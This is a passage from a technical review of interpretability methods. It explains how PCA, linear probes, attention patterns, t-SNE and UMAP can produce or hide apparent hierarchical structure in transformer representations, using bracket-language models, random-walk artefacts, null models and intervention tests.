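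For each layer and position, they wrote the centred hidden state $\phi$ as a sum of contributions from all 63 nodes:

$$\phi = \sum_Z A_Z\, e_Z + \epsilon$$

The vector $e_Z$ records which symbol node $Z$ has, $A_Z$ assigns each symbol a direction in the hidden state, and $\epsilon$ is the part that no such sum can explain. They fitted all the $A_Z$ together by least squares and defined a node's strength as its share of the variance:

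$$S_Z = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A_Z \Sigma_Z A_Z^\top)}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_\phi}$$

where $\Sigma_Z$ and $\Sigma_\phi$ are the covariances of $e_Z$ and $\phi$.

Unlike a probe, this method fits the nodes together. If a hidden state contains only the first token, a probe can still predict the token's parent better than chance, because the two are correlated. In the joint fit, the token explains the whole hidden state, so the parent's strength is zero. Probes can also succeed even when a layer's weights are random. At the second position, there are only 256 possible beginnings of a sequence, but the hidden state has 768 dimensions, so a linear probe could read off any property of the two tokens from such a layer.

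At the eighth token, which completes a pair, a block of four and a block of eight, the strongest node moves up the tree layer by layer.

| Layer | Strongest node at token 8 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parent of tokens 7–8 | 91.8% |
| 2 | Ancestor of tokens 5–8 | 78.5% |
| 3 | Ancestor of tokens 1–8 | 82.5% |
| 4 | Ancestor of tokens 1–8 | 82.9% |
| 5 | Ancestor of tokens 1–8 | 83.7% |

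At layer 3, most of the leading principal components would therefore reflect the symbol at that one ancestor. But a plot of the first two might show very little. Telling 32 symbols apart can take 31 directions, and if the variance were spread evenly over them, two components would capture only about 5% of the total. The plot wouldn't look like a tree either, because at this position one node dominates and the others are almost absent. The hierarchy becomes visible only when we compare layers and positions.

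In the middle of a block, the hidden state holds information about several levels of the tree. At token 31 in layer 3, the current token accounts for 30% of the variance, the parent of the last complete pair for 28%, the ancestor of the last complete block of four for 7%, and the ancestor of the last complete block of eight for under 3%. Information with a small share of the variance can still be easy to recover. At some positions in the same layer, a linear probe can perfectly read an ancestor of eight tokens that accounts for less than 10% of the variance.

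In the last layer, much of the variance reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. At token 30, the parent of the next, unseen pair accounts for 51% of the variance, compared with 8% for the parent of the pair that has just ended. PCA on the last layer would therefore mostly show the prediction, so earlier layers are better suited to finding the structure of the text so far.

Cagnetta and Acevedo also found a way to detect the levels without using the tree. They took the average inner product of hidden states $\tau$ positions apart:

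$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\,[\phi_{t-\tau}\cdot\phi_t]$$

where each $\phi$ is centred and scaled to an average squared length of 1. In layer 4, measured from token 31, this similarity falls in steps at distances of 2, 4 and 8, where the earlier token leaves a block. A principal component fitted at a single position can't show these steps, because they depend on pairs of positions.

All these results come from one set of rules and one training run. The sum of separate nodes also fits some hidden states badly. In the last layer, $\epsilon$ accounts for more than 30% of the variance at two thirds of the positions and reaches 67% at the third token. The model may be combining several nodes there in ways that a sum can't describe.

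### Brackets without bracket-shaped attention

The clearest counterexample to reading trees from attention comes from Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets. After "[()", the only bracket the model can close is the "[", so the natural solution is to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier work had found heads that do this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer models with one head per layer on two types of brackets nested up to four deep. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on sequences like those in training, but most of their attention patterns didn't follow the unmatched brackets.

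The patterns also changed from run to run. The team trained each type of model from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between the second-layer patterns on one bracket sequence. The average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. Clustering such heads would group them largely by their random starting weights.

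Their first theorem explains why so many patterns work. It shows that when the first layer of a two-layer model has already computed each bracket's type and depth, the second layer can solve the task at every length only if the two brackets in each matched pair cancel each other out.

To see why, suppose an opening "[" adds 1 along its own axis, and each later "()" adds a leftover of 0.1 along another. After 100 such pairs, the total is (1, 10). Layer normalisation rescales this to about (0.10, 0.99), shrinking the contribution of the unmatched "[" from 1 to 0.10. With enough pairs, any nonzero leftover would make the contribution of the bracket that determines the answer negligible, so the leftover must be zero.

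Write $s_o$ and $s_c$ for the attention scores of a matching opening and closing bracket, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ for their value vectors after layer normalisation has subtracted the mean. Cancelling out requires

$$e^{s_o} v_o + e^{s_c} v_c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_o - s_c = \ln\frac{\lVert v_c\rVert}{\lVert v_o\rVert}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which closing bracket the model is attending from, so the difference between the two scores can't depend on it either. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that it is necessary when the relevant value vectors don't vanish after normalisation, and sufficient in a construction with suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough MLP.

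The condition doesn't determine which brackets get the most attention. Uniform attention satisfies it because all the scores are equal. For instance, suppose "[" at depth 1 adds +1 along one axis, while "(" and ")" at depth 2 add +1 and −1 along another. Averaging equally over "[()" then leaves only the contribution from "[", however many copies of "()" follow. The team proves that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck sequences of any length, and models trained with attention fixed this way reached over 99% accuracy. Their attention patterns contain no information about the brackets, but the hidden state just after the second attention step records which brackets are still open.

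A second theorem covers models that make small errors. For sequences of length $N$, the leftover from a matched pair must shrink at least as fast as $1/N$ relative to the rest of the signal. But with two types of brackets, four levels of nesting and equal odds of opening and closing, the theorem applies only if the loss is below roughly $10^{-40}$ times a small constant at the shortest length the theorem covers. Trained models have far higher losses, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what an almost perfect model must do than for describing the models in the experiments.

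The third theorem is about weights instead of attention. If a random transformer is large enough, then with high probability, setting some of its weights to zero can turn it into a close copy of any given smaller one. Many layers can be made to pass their input through unchanged, so any one matrix may be in a layer that contributes nothing. Two models that compute different things can therefore have exactly the same matrix there. This rules out identifying a model from a single weight matrix, but not analysing all the weights together.

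A deeper transformer can copy the two-layer solution and leave its extra layers idle, so larger models also have solutions without bracket-shaped attention. The proofs don't cover whether training finds these solutions, and heads with recognisable grammatical functions, such as BERT's direct-object head, do appear in models trained on natural language.

The 97% models were also trained only on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, and their accuracy was far from optimal on sequences of 400 to 500. Some of their attention patterns may have lacked bracket structure because the models hadn't fully learned the task. Models that came closer to meeting the balance condition did better on long sequences, and they improved further when training penalized them for changing their predictions after matched brackets were added in front. Balance was therefore a better guide to how well a model would handle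 long sequences than how tree-like its attention looked.

### When a tree-like pattern is evidence

A tree-like attention pattern is good evidence that the tree shaped the model if a comparable model without the tree wouldn't have the pattern. The blocks in the models of Garnier-Brun and colleagues meet this condition because they shrink with the cut-off. BERT's direct-object head meets a weaker version of it because no fixed offset comes close to the head's accuracy. Neither result shows that the model's predictions depend on the pattern. Wen and colleagues give an example where the predictions don't depend on it. They trained a four-layer model to copy bracket sequences, and some of its heads attended only to closing brackets. Copying a token requires no information from other tokens, so this pattern was irrelevant to the task.

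The absence of a tree-like pattern is usually much weaker evidence and can't rule out a proposed mechanism, since even uniform attention can solve the bracket task. Missing connections can rule one out, because tokens exchange information only through the heads. If no chain of attention weights leads from one token to another, the model can't use the first when it processes the second.

If an ancestor doesn't show up in the first two principal components of the hidden states, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because an ancestor that accounts for a few per cent of the variance can still be perfectly readable. A probe that failed at every layer despite plenty of training data would be stronger evidence, although a linear probe could still miss a tree that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Repeating the training from several random starting points also matters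 for both tools, because a researcher who examined a single run of the bracket models could have found an orderly pattern, or none, and drawn the wrong conclusion about how transformers process brackets.

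## Patterns that appear without any hierarchy, and patterns a plot loses

Repeating training runs helps rule out patterns that arose by chance in one run, but some patterns come from the method of analysis and appear every time. PCA turns a random walk into smooth curves, and the components explain shares of variance much like those for tree-structured data. Two popular nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, can show clear clusters even when the distances between points barely differ. A plot can also miss a real group, because a group that is distinct in the full data may not be visible in the first three principal components.

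### PCA on a random walk

A random walk adds one independent random step after another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps. The $k$-th component's share of the variance is about

$$e_k \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. With $n$ states in the walk, the score of state $t$ on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. The first component therefore runs smoothly from one end of the walk to the other, and the second goes down and comes back up. Plotted against each other they form a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Other pairs give more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves, which appear whenever two waves of different frequency drive the two axes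 of a plot. A simulated walk of 1000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

The randomness disappears because of how a walk adds up its steps. Put the steps in the rows of a table $R$ and the states in the rows of $X$. Then $X = AR$, where the summation matrix $A$ has ones on and below its diagonal, so that row $t$ adds the first $t$ steps. The inner products between states are

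$$XX^\top = A\,RR^\top A^\top \approx AA^\top$$

The approximation holds because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, which makes $RR^\top$ close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This leaves a fixed matrix whose entry for two states is the number of steps they share, so any two walks of the same length give nearly the same plot.

A walk with four states is small enough to write out. If the steps are perpendicular and have length 1, centring and PCA give these scores:

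| Component | Share | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

States 1 and 4 have the same score on the second component, although they are farther apart than any other pair. The process never turned back, but someone looking at that component alone could conclude that it returned to where it started.

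The result holds for steps from any distribution with a mean of zero and finite variance, as long as the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts in a constant direction, the first component of a long walk follows the direction of the drift, and the others behave like those of a walk without drift. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the previous one, leaves the limiting shares of variance unchanged. A pull towards a central point makes the shares more equal, and in the extreme case the states become independent samples. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the path of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during training, and found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

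The same problem has arisen in biology, where earlier studies had concluded that a few dimensions could describe how influenza viruses differ in their reactions with antibodies. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High dimensional random walks can appear low dimensional*, argued that the measurements instead suggest a random walk in many dimensions. According to an abstract of the work by Moore, Ahmed and Antia, the illusion also appears in multidimensional scaling, the method Clark and colleagues used to map BERT's heads, so switching between that method and principal component analysis does not avoid the problem.

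### Hidden states followed through the layers

Hidden states are especially prone to showing such patterns because each one is a running total of what the layers have added so far. A model with 32 layers produces 33 successive states for a token, counting the embedding, often in a space of several thousand dimensions. If every layer added an unrelated vector of the same length, PCA on those 33 states would still give a smooth arc, with 61% of the variance on the first component and 15% on the second. The arc would turn in the middle layers, which could be misread as early layers building something up and late layers taking it down.

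A smooth progression through the layers, like the one Ning and colleagues plotted, shows that the states move, but not that successive updates are related. Repeating the analysis on new texts may not show that they are related either. If each layer adds its own vector to every token, whatever the text, the arc traced by the average path will be the same for every sample, even if the vectors from different layers are as unrelated as random steps.

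The same applies to models followed through training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA to trace curves from the outputs of small transformers at successive training checkpoints. Its appendix warns that such curves need not come from a meaningful signal. The paper treats its curves as meaningful only because they agree with a separate measurement, the models' loss on inputs unlike those in training.

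### Waves from smoothness alone

Wave-shaped components can come from accumulated steps, but also from smoothness in general. Shinn (2023) described "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA finds in data that don't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2024) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that these oscillations arise when signals change gradually over time or space, or when the same brief signal occurs at slightly different times.

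Konstantin (2012), a blogger, demonstrates the second cause. He generated a vector of 250 numbers, made up of 50 random levels repeated five times each, then made 1000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The vector contains no wave, but the principal components of the copies are sines and cosines. Because all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between two coordinates depends only on the distance between them. Shifting a wave only changes its phase, so waves are eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar link between principal component analysis and Fourier analysis for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every location.

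Language models process many things that vary gradually, such as token positions, years and numbers. When nearby positions have similar hidden states, and the similarity depends mainly on the distance between positions, PCA will place them along a wavy curve. The wavy curve of positions that Ning and colleagues found in GPT-2 may reflect how the model encodes position, but the wavy shape alone is weak evidence for that.

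Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues faced this objection in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers form a helix in the first three principal components, and the team gave several reasons for thinking the helix is real.

They kept only the first few components, set the rest to zero and ran the remainder of the network, which kept most of its accuracy. This shows that the leading components contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence for the helix. The first components of any smooth sequence preserve the order of its items, and a network may need little more than that order to predict something that changes gradually.

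The second reason is more convincing. In a phantom oscillation, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The nuclear vectors also separate even numbers of protons from odd ones. Smoothness can't produce that split, because the split puts neighbouring numbers on opposite sides. The team also fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its shape. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, while widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. These effects link the curve to the network's predictions, which a plot alone can't do.

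Networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, also contain real curves. In an example from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the first two principal components of the number vectors both have frequency 35, and the next two both have frequency 8. Each pair forms a circle. A smooth continuum would put the lowest frequency first, so something else must make frequency 35 dominant. The plotted shape still depends on which two components are chosen, and plotting the first against the third gives a Lissajous curve because their frequencies differ.

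### Telling a continuum from a tree

The principal components had 60%, 20% and 20% shares of the variance for the small tree of birds, fish, flowers and trees, and they have 68%, 20% and 12% for the four-state walk. A first component with about 60% of the variance is therefore not evidence of a broad split between categories. The shares are just as close in larger examples. One such example is a tree with eight leaves and two branches at every node. Every vector has length 1, and the inner products are 0.8 between siblings, 0.6 between leaves that share only the next node up, and 0 across the top split.

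| Component | Tree with eight leaves | Walk with eight states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 12% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 4% | 3% |
| 6 | 4% | 3% |
| 7 | 4% | 2% |

The walk seems to split repeatedly. Its first component is positive for one half of the states and negative for the other. The second changes sign in the middle of each half, which divides the walk into quarters, and the fourth changes sign in the middle of each quarter. A researcher who records only the signs of these three components can place all eight states in a binary tree.

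The tree and the walk differ most clearly in their scores on the first component. Four of the tree's leaves score 0.61 and four score −0.61, so a gap of 1.22 separates two groups of identical scores. The walk's states score 1.26, 1.07, 0.71, 0.25, −0.25, −0.71, −1.07 and −1.26. The middle gap is 0.50 and the gaps next to it are 0.46, so there is no natural place to divide the states into groups. Scores for real categories are noisier, but they should still cluster around a few levels instead of changing gradually from one end to the other.

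Eigenvalues also help distinguish the tree from the walk. In the tree, the second and third components explain equal amounts of variance, while in the walk the second explains about twice as much as the third. Eigenvalues from real data are never exactly equal, so it helps to fit PCA on several samples of contexts. If the second and third axes rotate within the same plane from sample to sample, their eigenvalues are probably tied. The walk's axes should stay in place.

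Tied components alone don't prove branching, because items arranged in a circle, such as months, also produce them: each frequency needs both a sine and a cosine. The scores distinguish a circle from a node with three branches, since the months spread around a ring and the branches form three clumps.

Gaps between groups can also come from the choice of words. If a model arranges animals continuously by size and the researcher picks only insects and elephants, the plot will show two well-separated groups. Adding mice, dogs and sheep would fill the gap, so researchers should search for items that might lie inside a gap before concluding that it is real.

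The shares can't reflect any of this, because they depend only on the covariance matrix. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three datasets that have the same principal components: a single round cloud, several clouds, and a drawing of a dinosaur. They note that a method that follows distances along the drawing would find that the dinosaur is a single line.

### What t-SNE and UMAP do to distances

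Nonlinear methods can follow such a line, but they change distances in ways that are hard to undo. t-SNE first turns the distances from each point $i$ into weights on its neighbours:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the original distance, and the algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the page until similar weights, computed from the plotted distances, match the original weights as closely as possible.

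Adding the same number to every squared distance leaves these weights unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Suppose there are two groups, with points 1 apart if they are in the same group and 2 apart if they are in different groups. In a space of thousands of dimensions, adding independent noise of squared length 10 to every vector increases each squared distance by about 20. The distances become 4.58 and 4.90, a difference of only 7%, but the t-SNE plot stays almost the same. This may help someone looking for weak groups, but the white space between the clusters doesn't show whether the real distances differ by a factor of two or by 7%.

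*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives examples of this and other failures. In one, t-SNE draws two distinct clusters from points that are all nearly the same distance apart. In another, adding a single badly placed point makes two real clusters appear as one shapeless blob. Another plot shows two tidy clusters, with no sign that a third of the points are outliers.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the original data. If strong clusters exist, t-SNE will usually show them, but clusters in the plot don't imply that the data contain strong ones.

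For hierarchies, t-SNE's treatment of large distances is the bigger problem. With $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, neighbours at distances of 1, 3 and 4 get weights proportional to 0.37, 0.0001 and 0.0000001. The last two are both practically zero, so almost nothing in t-SNE's objective favours placing the group at distance 3 closer than the group at distance 4. Yet that difference shows that birds are closer to fish than to plants. A t-SNE plot may therefore show the finest groups in a tree correctly but arrange them almost arbitrarily.

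UMAP has similar limits. It links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and searches for a layout that keeps linked points together. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) list two common faults of UMAP in *Embryology of a Language Model*. It does not preserve global structure, and it draws the data as roughly equally dense everywhere. A tight group and a loose one can then look alike, which removes the information that merge heights would provide. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a guide to analysing recordings of brain activity, recommends treating both methods as exploratory and comparing them with a linear baseline.

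In *Blessing of Dimensionality*, Morse found that UMAP draws a random walk in many dimensions as a simple line, because each state's nearest neighbours are the states just before and after it. The line avoids the false turn in the PCA plot, but it shows only the order of the states.

### A group of spacing tokens that three components hid

The UMAP study by Wang and colleagues shows the opposite error, in which PCA hides a group. They analyzed susceptibilities, rather than hidden states, from a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Some changes to a head's weights worsen the model's predictions overall, and the head's susceptibility for a given token measures how much those changes also worsen the prediction of that token. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token. Each token in its context gets a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and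 the team computed 260,000 of these vectors.

The first three components explained 95.2%, 2.6% and 0.6% of the variance, so by the usual standards a plot of them leaves out almost nothing. The first component mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole favour or suppress a token.

UMAP showed a group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that stuck out from the main body of points, which the team called the spacing fin. These tokens follow other spacing tokens, and those nearer the edge of the fin follow more of them on average. In the plot of the first three principal components, the same tokens sit in a dense clump among the others. The team concluded that the information separating them lies in the fourth component and beyond. A streak of tokens containing digits likewise appears only in the fifth component.

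To guard against false clusters, the team varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8000 and discarded any feature that did not appear every time. They also went back to the original 16 numbers and found that the average susceptibilities change as the number of preceding spaces rises. A spacing fin also appeared in three other models trained from different starting points, although it developed differently in some of them. These results make it unlikely that the group is an artifact of UMAP.

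The fin isn't evidence of a hierarchy, because a count of preceding spaces is a continuum. It also isn't direct evidence about hidden states, whose principal components might show the spacing tokens clearly or not at all. UMAP wasn't the only way to find the fin. With just 16 dimensions, a researcher could have looked at every component, or removed the first one and colored the remaining plots by type of token. That search is much harder in a space of several thousand dimensions, where a nonlinear plot may be a sensible way to decide where to look.

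*Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) describes a similar case in recordings of grid cells, which help rats keep track of their location. PCA showed that the cells' activity mostly occupies about six dimensions, and UMAP showed that within those dimensions it forms a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. Theoretical work had already predicted a torus, so the plot was much harder to dismiss as an artefact.

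### Null models for both tools

A null model keeps some properties of the data but lacks the structure a researcher hopes to find. Running the same analysis on the null model shows how much of the result those properties can explain. The conclusions a researcher can draw from the comparison therefore depend on which properties the null model keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | What can still pass the test |
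|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The vectors and all distances between them | The link between each vector and its label | A continuum along which the labels change |
| Permuted entries | The values in each column | Relations between columns and the order of rows | Any smooth sequence, including a random walk |
| Smooth surrogate | The order of the items and how fast they change | Branches, gaps and purposeful turns | Groups that the architecture creates without training |
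| Random-weight network | The architecture and the input texts | Everything learned in training | A learned continuum |

When Nava and Wyart shuffled labels by moving the word vectors to random positions in a WordNet tree, they tested only whether the right words were in the right places. The variances of the components stayed the same because the vectors had not changed. Even if the vectors formed a line from small animals to large ones, with no hierarchy, labels such as "insect" and "mammal" would still fit them much better than shuffled labels would.

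Shuffling the entries within each column separately gives a baseline for explained variance, and it can also be used as a formal test. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neurons, describes the usual procedure, which is to repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and count how often a shuffled table gives a larger share of explained variance than the real one. This works well for testing whether the columns are related at all.

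A random walk passes that test easily. For 33 states in 4096 dimensions, the first component explains 61% of the variance. After permutation, the rows are nearly independent, and the first component explains only about 4%. None of the 10,000 shuffles is likely to come close to 61%, so the result is highly significant. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the states are independent, but that hypothesis was obviously false because each state contains all the steps before it. The result is therefore not evidence that the steps follow any pattern.

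A smooth surrogate keeps that dependence. For hidden states followed through the layers, the researcher can keep the length of each layer's update, randomize its direction, add the updates up again and rerun PCA. Repeating this many times shows which shares of variance and which turns unrelated updates of the same sizes would produce. For ordered items such as token positions, the researcher can use random vectors with the same similarity at each distance as the real data. If this similarity fully describes the covariance of the real data, the surrogates have the same shares of variance by design, so only gaps in the PCA scores can provide evidence of branches.

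Comparing a trained transformer with one that has random weights can help show which patterns depend on training. The untrained model still receives real sentences, so repeated words and shared positions can make some of its hidden states similar. Attention also averages vectors, which can pull tokens together without any learning. Groups that appear equally clearly in both models are therefore poor evidence of learned structure. Variance shares need careful comparison, because an untrained model may lack the very long vectors that dominate PCA in many trained ones.

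Attention heads need the same range of tests. If many heads are described by 20 features that all rise steadily with depth, the heads lie evenly along a line with no clusters. Dividing them into an early and a late half still gives a mean silhouette score of about 0.63, which many people would accept as clear separation. Permuting each feature across the heads destroys the line, and the score for two groups falls to about 0.04. The permutation test has again detected an order, but the result looks like evidence of clusters.

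A better comparison for heads would use surrogates in which the distance between two heads depends only on how many layers apart they are. The average distance at each separation would match the real model's. The three clusters of layers that Bian and colleagues saw in BERT would be more convincing if the real dendrogram had larger jumps between its merge heights than the surrogates' dendrograms do.

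## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A tree can pass every null-model test even if the transformer doesn't use it to make predictions. To find out whether the transformer uses it, researchers have to change the structure and measure the effect on the output. Variance is a poor guide to which principal components matter, although researchers often start with the components that have the most variance.

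### Equally important features with unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on several tasks at once and compared how much variance each task took up. In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network without attention receives 32 binary inputs and has two outputs. One output has to copy a single input, and the other has to report whether the sum of four different inputs is odd:

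$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W+X+Y+Z) \bmod 2$$

The remaining 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network computes both features perfectly on new inputs. The team then predicted the centred vector $\phi$ in the last hidden layer from each feature's value $f$ by linear regression. The feature's share of the variance is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f - \phi\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

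where $W_f$ holds the regression weights.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. When plotted on the first two principal components, the vectors form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature has no clear effect on this plot and shows up only in later components. Someone who saw only this plot could conclude that the network only copies an input.

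The outputs can be equally accurate because the last layer can compensate for the difference in variance. If each feature lies along one direction, a feature with a tenth of the variance has a spread about 3.2 times smaller, and an output weight about 3.2 times larger makes up for it.

Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. The hard feature can also take several forms inside the network, which spreads its variance over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when they also counted all the variance explained by the hard feature's four inputs.

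They found similar biases in transformers, where features that the model outputs earlier in a sequence tend to get more variance. The direction of the bias can change with the architecture, the optimiser and the task. In a hierarchy of concepts, a broad split could therefore dominate a PCA plot because the model learned it early, even if the finer splits matter just as much for its predictions.

Measures of similarity have the same problem. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks by how well the distances between inputs in one match those in the other. Suppose a network represents an easy feature as ±3.16 along one direction and a hard feature as ±1 along a perpendicular one. A difference in the easy feature then adds 40 to the squared distance between two inputs, while a difference in the hard feature adds only 4. Over many random pairs, these squared distances correlate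 at 0.995 with those of a network that has only the easy feature, and at 0.10 with those of a network that has only the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues found that trained networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. If distances between concepts match in two language models, this may therefore mean only that the models share their most prominent features.

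How easily a probe can read a feature also doesn't reliably show whether the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this with features from a sparse autoencoder. It reports that removing the full direction under study changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe had roughly a third of that effect. Removing another set of 16 had two thirds of it, although this shifted the probe's output much less than removing the first set did. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that researchers need to measure explained variance and behavioural effects separately.

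Many low-variance directions contain only noise, so ignoring variance altogether would not solve the problem. In the network with two outputs, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the result.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

If a few components or clusters captured everything a model uses, the model should work equally well without the rest. Friedman and colleagues tested this by building simplified proxies, copies of a model with some of its representations replaced by projections or cluster centres. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 sequences from Dyck-(20,10), the Dyck language with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting.

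A known solution to this task uses both layers. The first head attends equally to all the brackets so far, counting opening brackets as +1 and closing brackets as −1. After $t$ brackets, the average is the depth divided by $t$, and the MLP turns this into a separate vector for each depth. The second head uses these vectors to find the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one the model has to close next.

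The trained models looked much like this. In PCA plots of the second head's queries and keys, a vector's direction mainly reflected depth and its length reflected position. When the team grouped the queries and keys into 16 clusters each, most query clusters were closest to a key cluster with the same depth. Both analyses suggested that the model matches brackets by depth.

To test how complete this picture was, the team simplified the second head in three ways:

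- They projected its queries and keys onto a few leading singular directions, which play the role of principal components here.
- They replaced each query and key with the nearest cluster centre.
- They left the queries and keys alone but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket, which they call one-hot attention.

The directions and centres were computed from 1,000 training sequences. Each proxy was then compared with the original model by how often their predictions matched and by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention patterns. The test predictions were closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening bracket.

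| Test sequences | Original model | Projection or clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with new bracket types | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% correct | Clearly worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A proxy that kept only four of 32 dimensions reproduced nearly 100% of the model's predictions on familiar structures but often differed from the model on new ones. Length can't fully explain this gap, because the familiar sequences had at most 30 tokens and the gap also appeared on new structures of at most 32.

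One of the leading components separates odd depths from even ones. This is useful because an even number of brackets always lies between two matching brackets, which rules out half the positions. On short sequences with new structures, the simplified models usually attended to a bracket too far back, by an even number of positions. The projection had kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the precision needed to tell depth 4 from depth 6.

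The original model made similar mistakes, often attending to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. An eight-dimensional proxy reproduced this pattern at the depths seen in training. But at depths 11 and 12 the proxy failed in cases that the original model handled correctly, so it was useful for explaining errors at the training depths but not for predicting how the model would handle deeper nesting.

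There are two plausible causes. The training sequences never go beyond depth 10, so a projection fitted to them may leave out directions that the model uses for greater depths. Alternatively, the relevant directions may vary too little in the training data to appear in the leading components. Refitting the projection on deeper sequences would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

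The one-hot attention proxy erred in the opposite direction. It did better than the original model, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the model's ability. At large depths, the original model sometimes gave the correct bracket the most attention but still made the wrong prediction because other brackets received too much. One-hot attention removed the attention to those brackets, which corrected some of these errors.

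The team repeated the projection test on larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. These had four layers of four heads, and the team simplified one head at a time. The proxies matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions, at every number of dimensions tested. Java with deeper nesting showed no such gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

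The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Reducing one head to 16 dimensions lowered the match on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head behaves like an induction head, which has to find a particular earlier word. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, where local context is probably enough.

In another test, on translating instructions into commands, one kind of new input produced no gap and another produced a small one. All these models are small, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown. The results still show that a few components can reproduce almost all of a model's predictions on familiar inputs without capturing how it generalises.

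### Removing or swapping a component

A direct test edits the hidden state and lets the rest of the model run. If hidden state $x$ has score $t$ on component $v$, the researcher can remove the component or replace the score with one from another input:

$$x_{\text{removed}} = x - t\,v, \qquad x_{\text{swapped}} = x + (t_{\text{other}} - t)\,v$$

An advantage of this kind of experiment, according to *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), is that the model itself processes the edited representation, so any feature that changes the answer is relevant to the task.

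For a hierarchy, the edit has to change the right answers and leave the others alone. In the earlier example with four concepts, the scores on the three components are:

| Concept | Animal–plant | Bird–fish | Flower–tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Fish | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Flower | −0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Tree | −0.55 | 0 | −0.45 |

Replacing the bird–fish score of "bird" with that of "fish" moves "bird" exactly to where "fish" is. If the model uses this part of the hierarchy, it should then predict scales instead of feathers but still treat the concept as an animal. If the model also stops treating the concept as an animal, the edit has affected more than the distinction between birds and fish.

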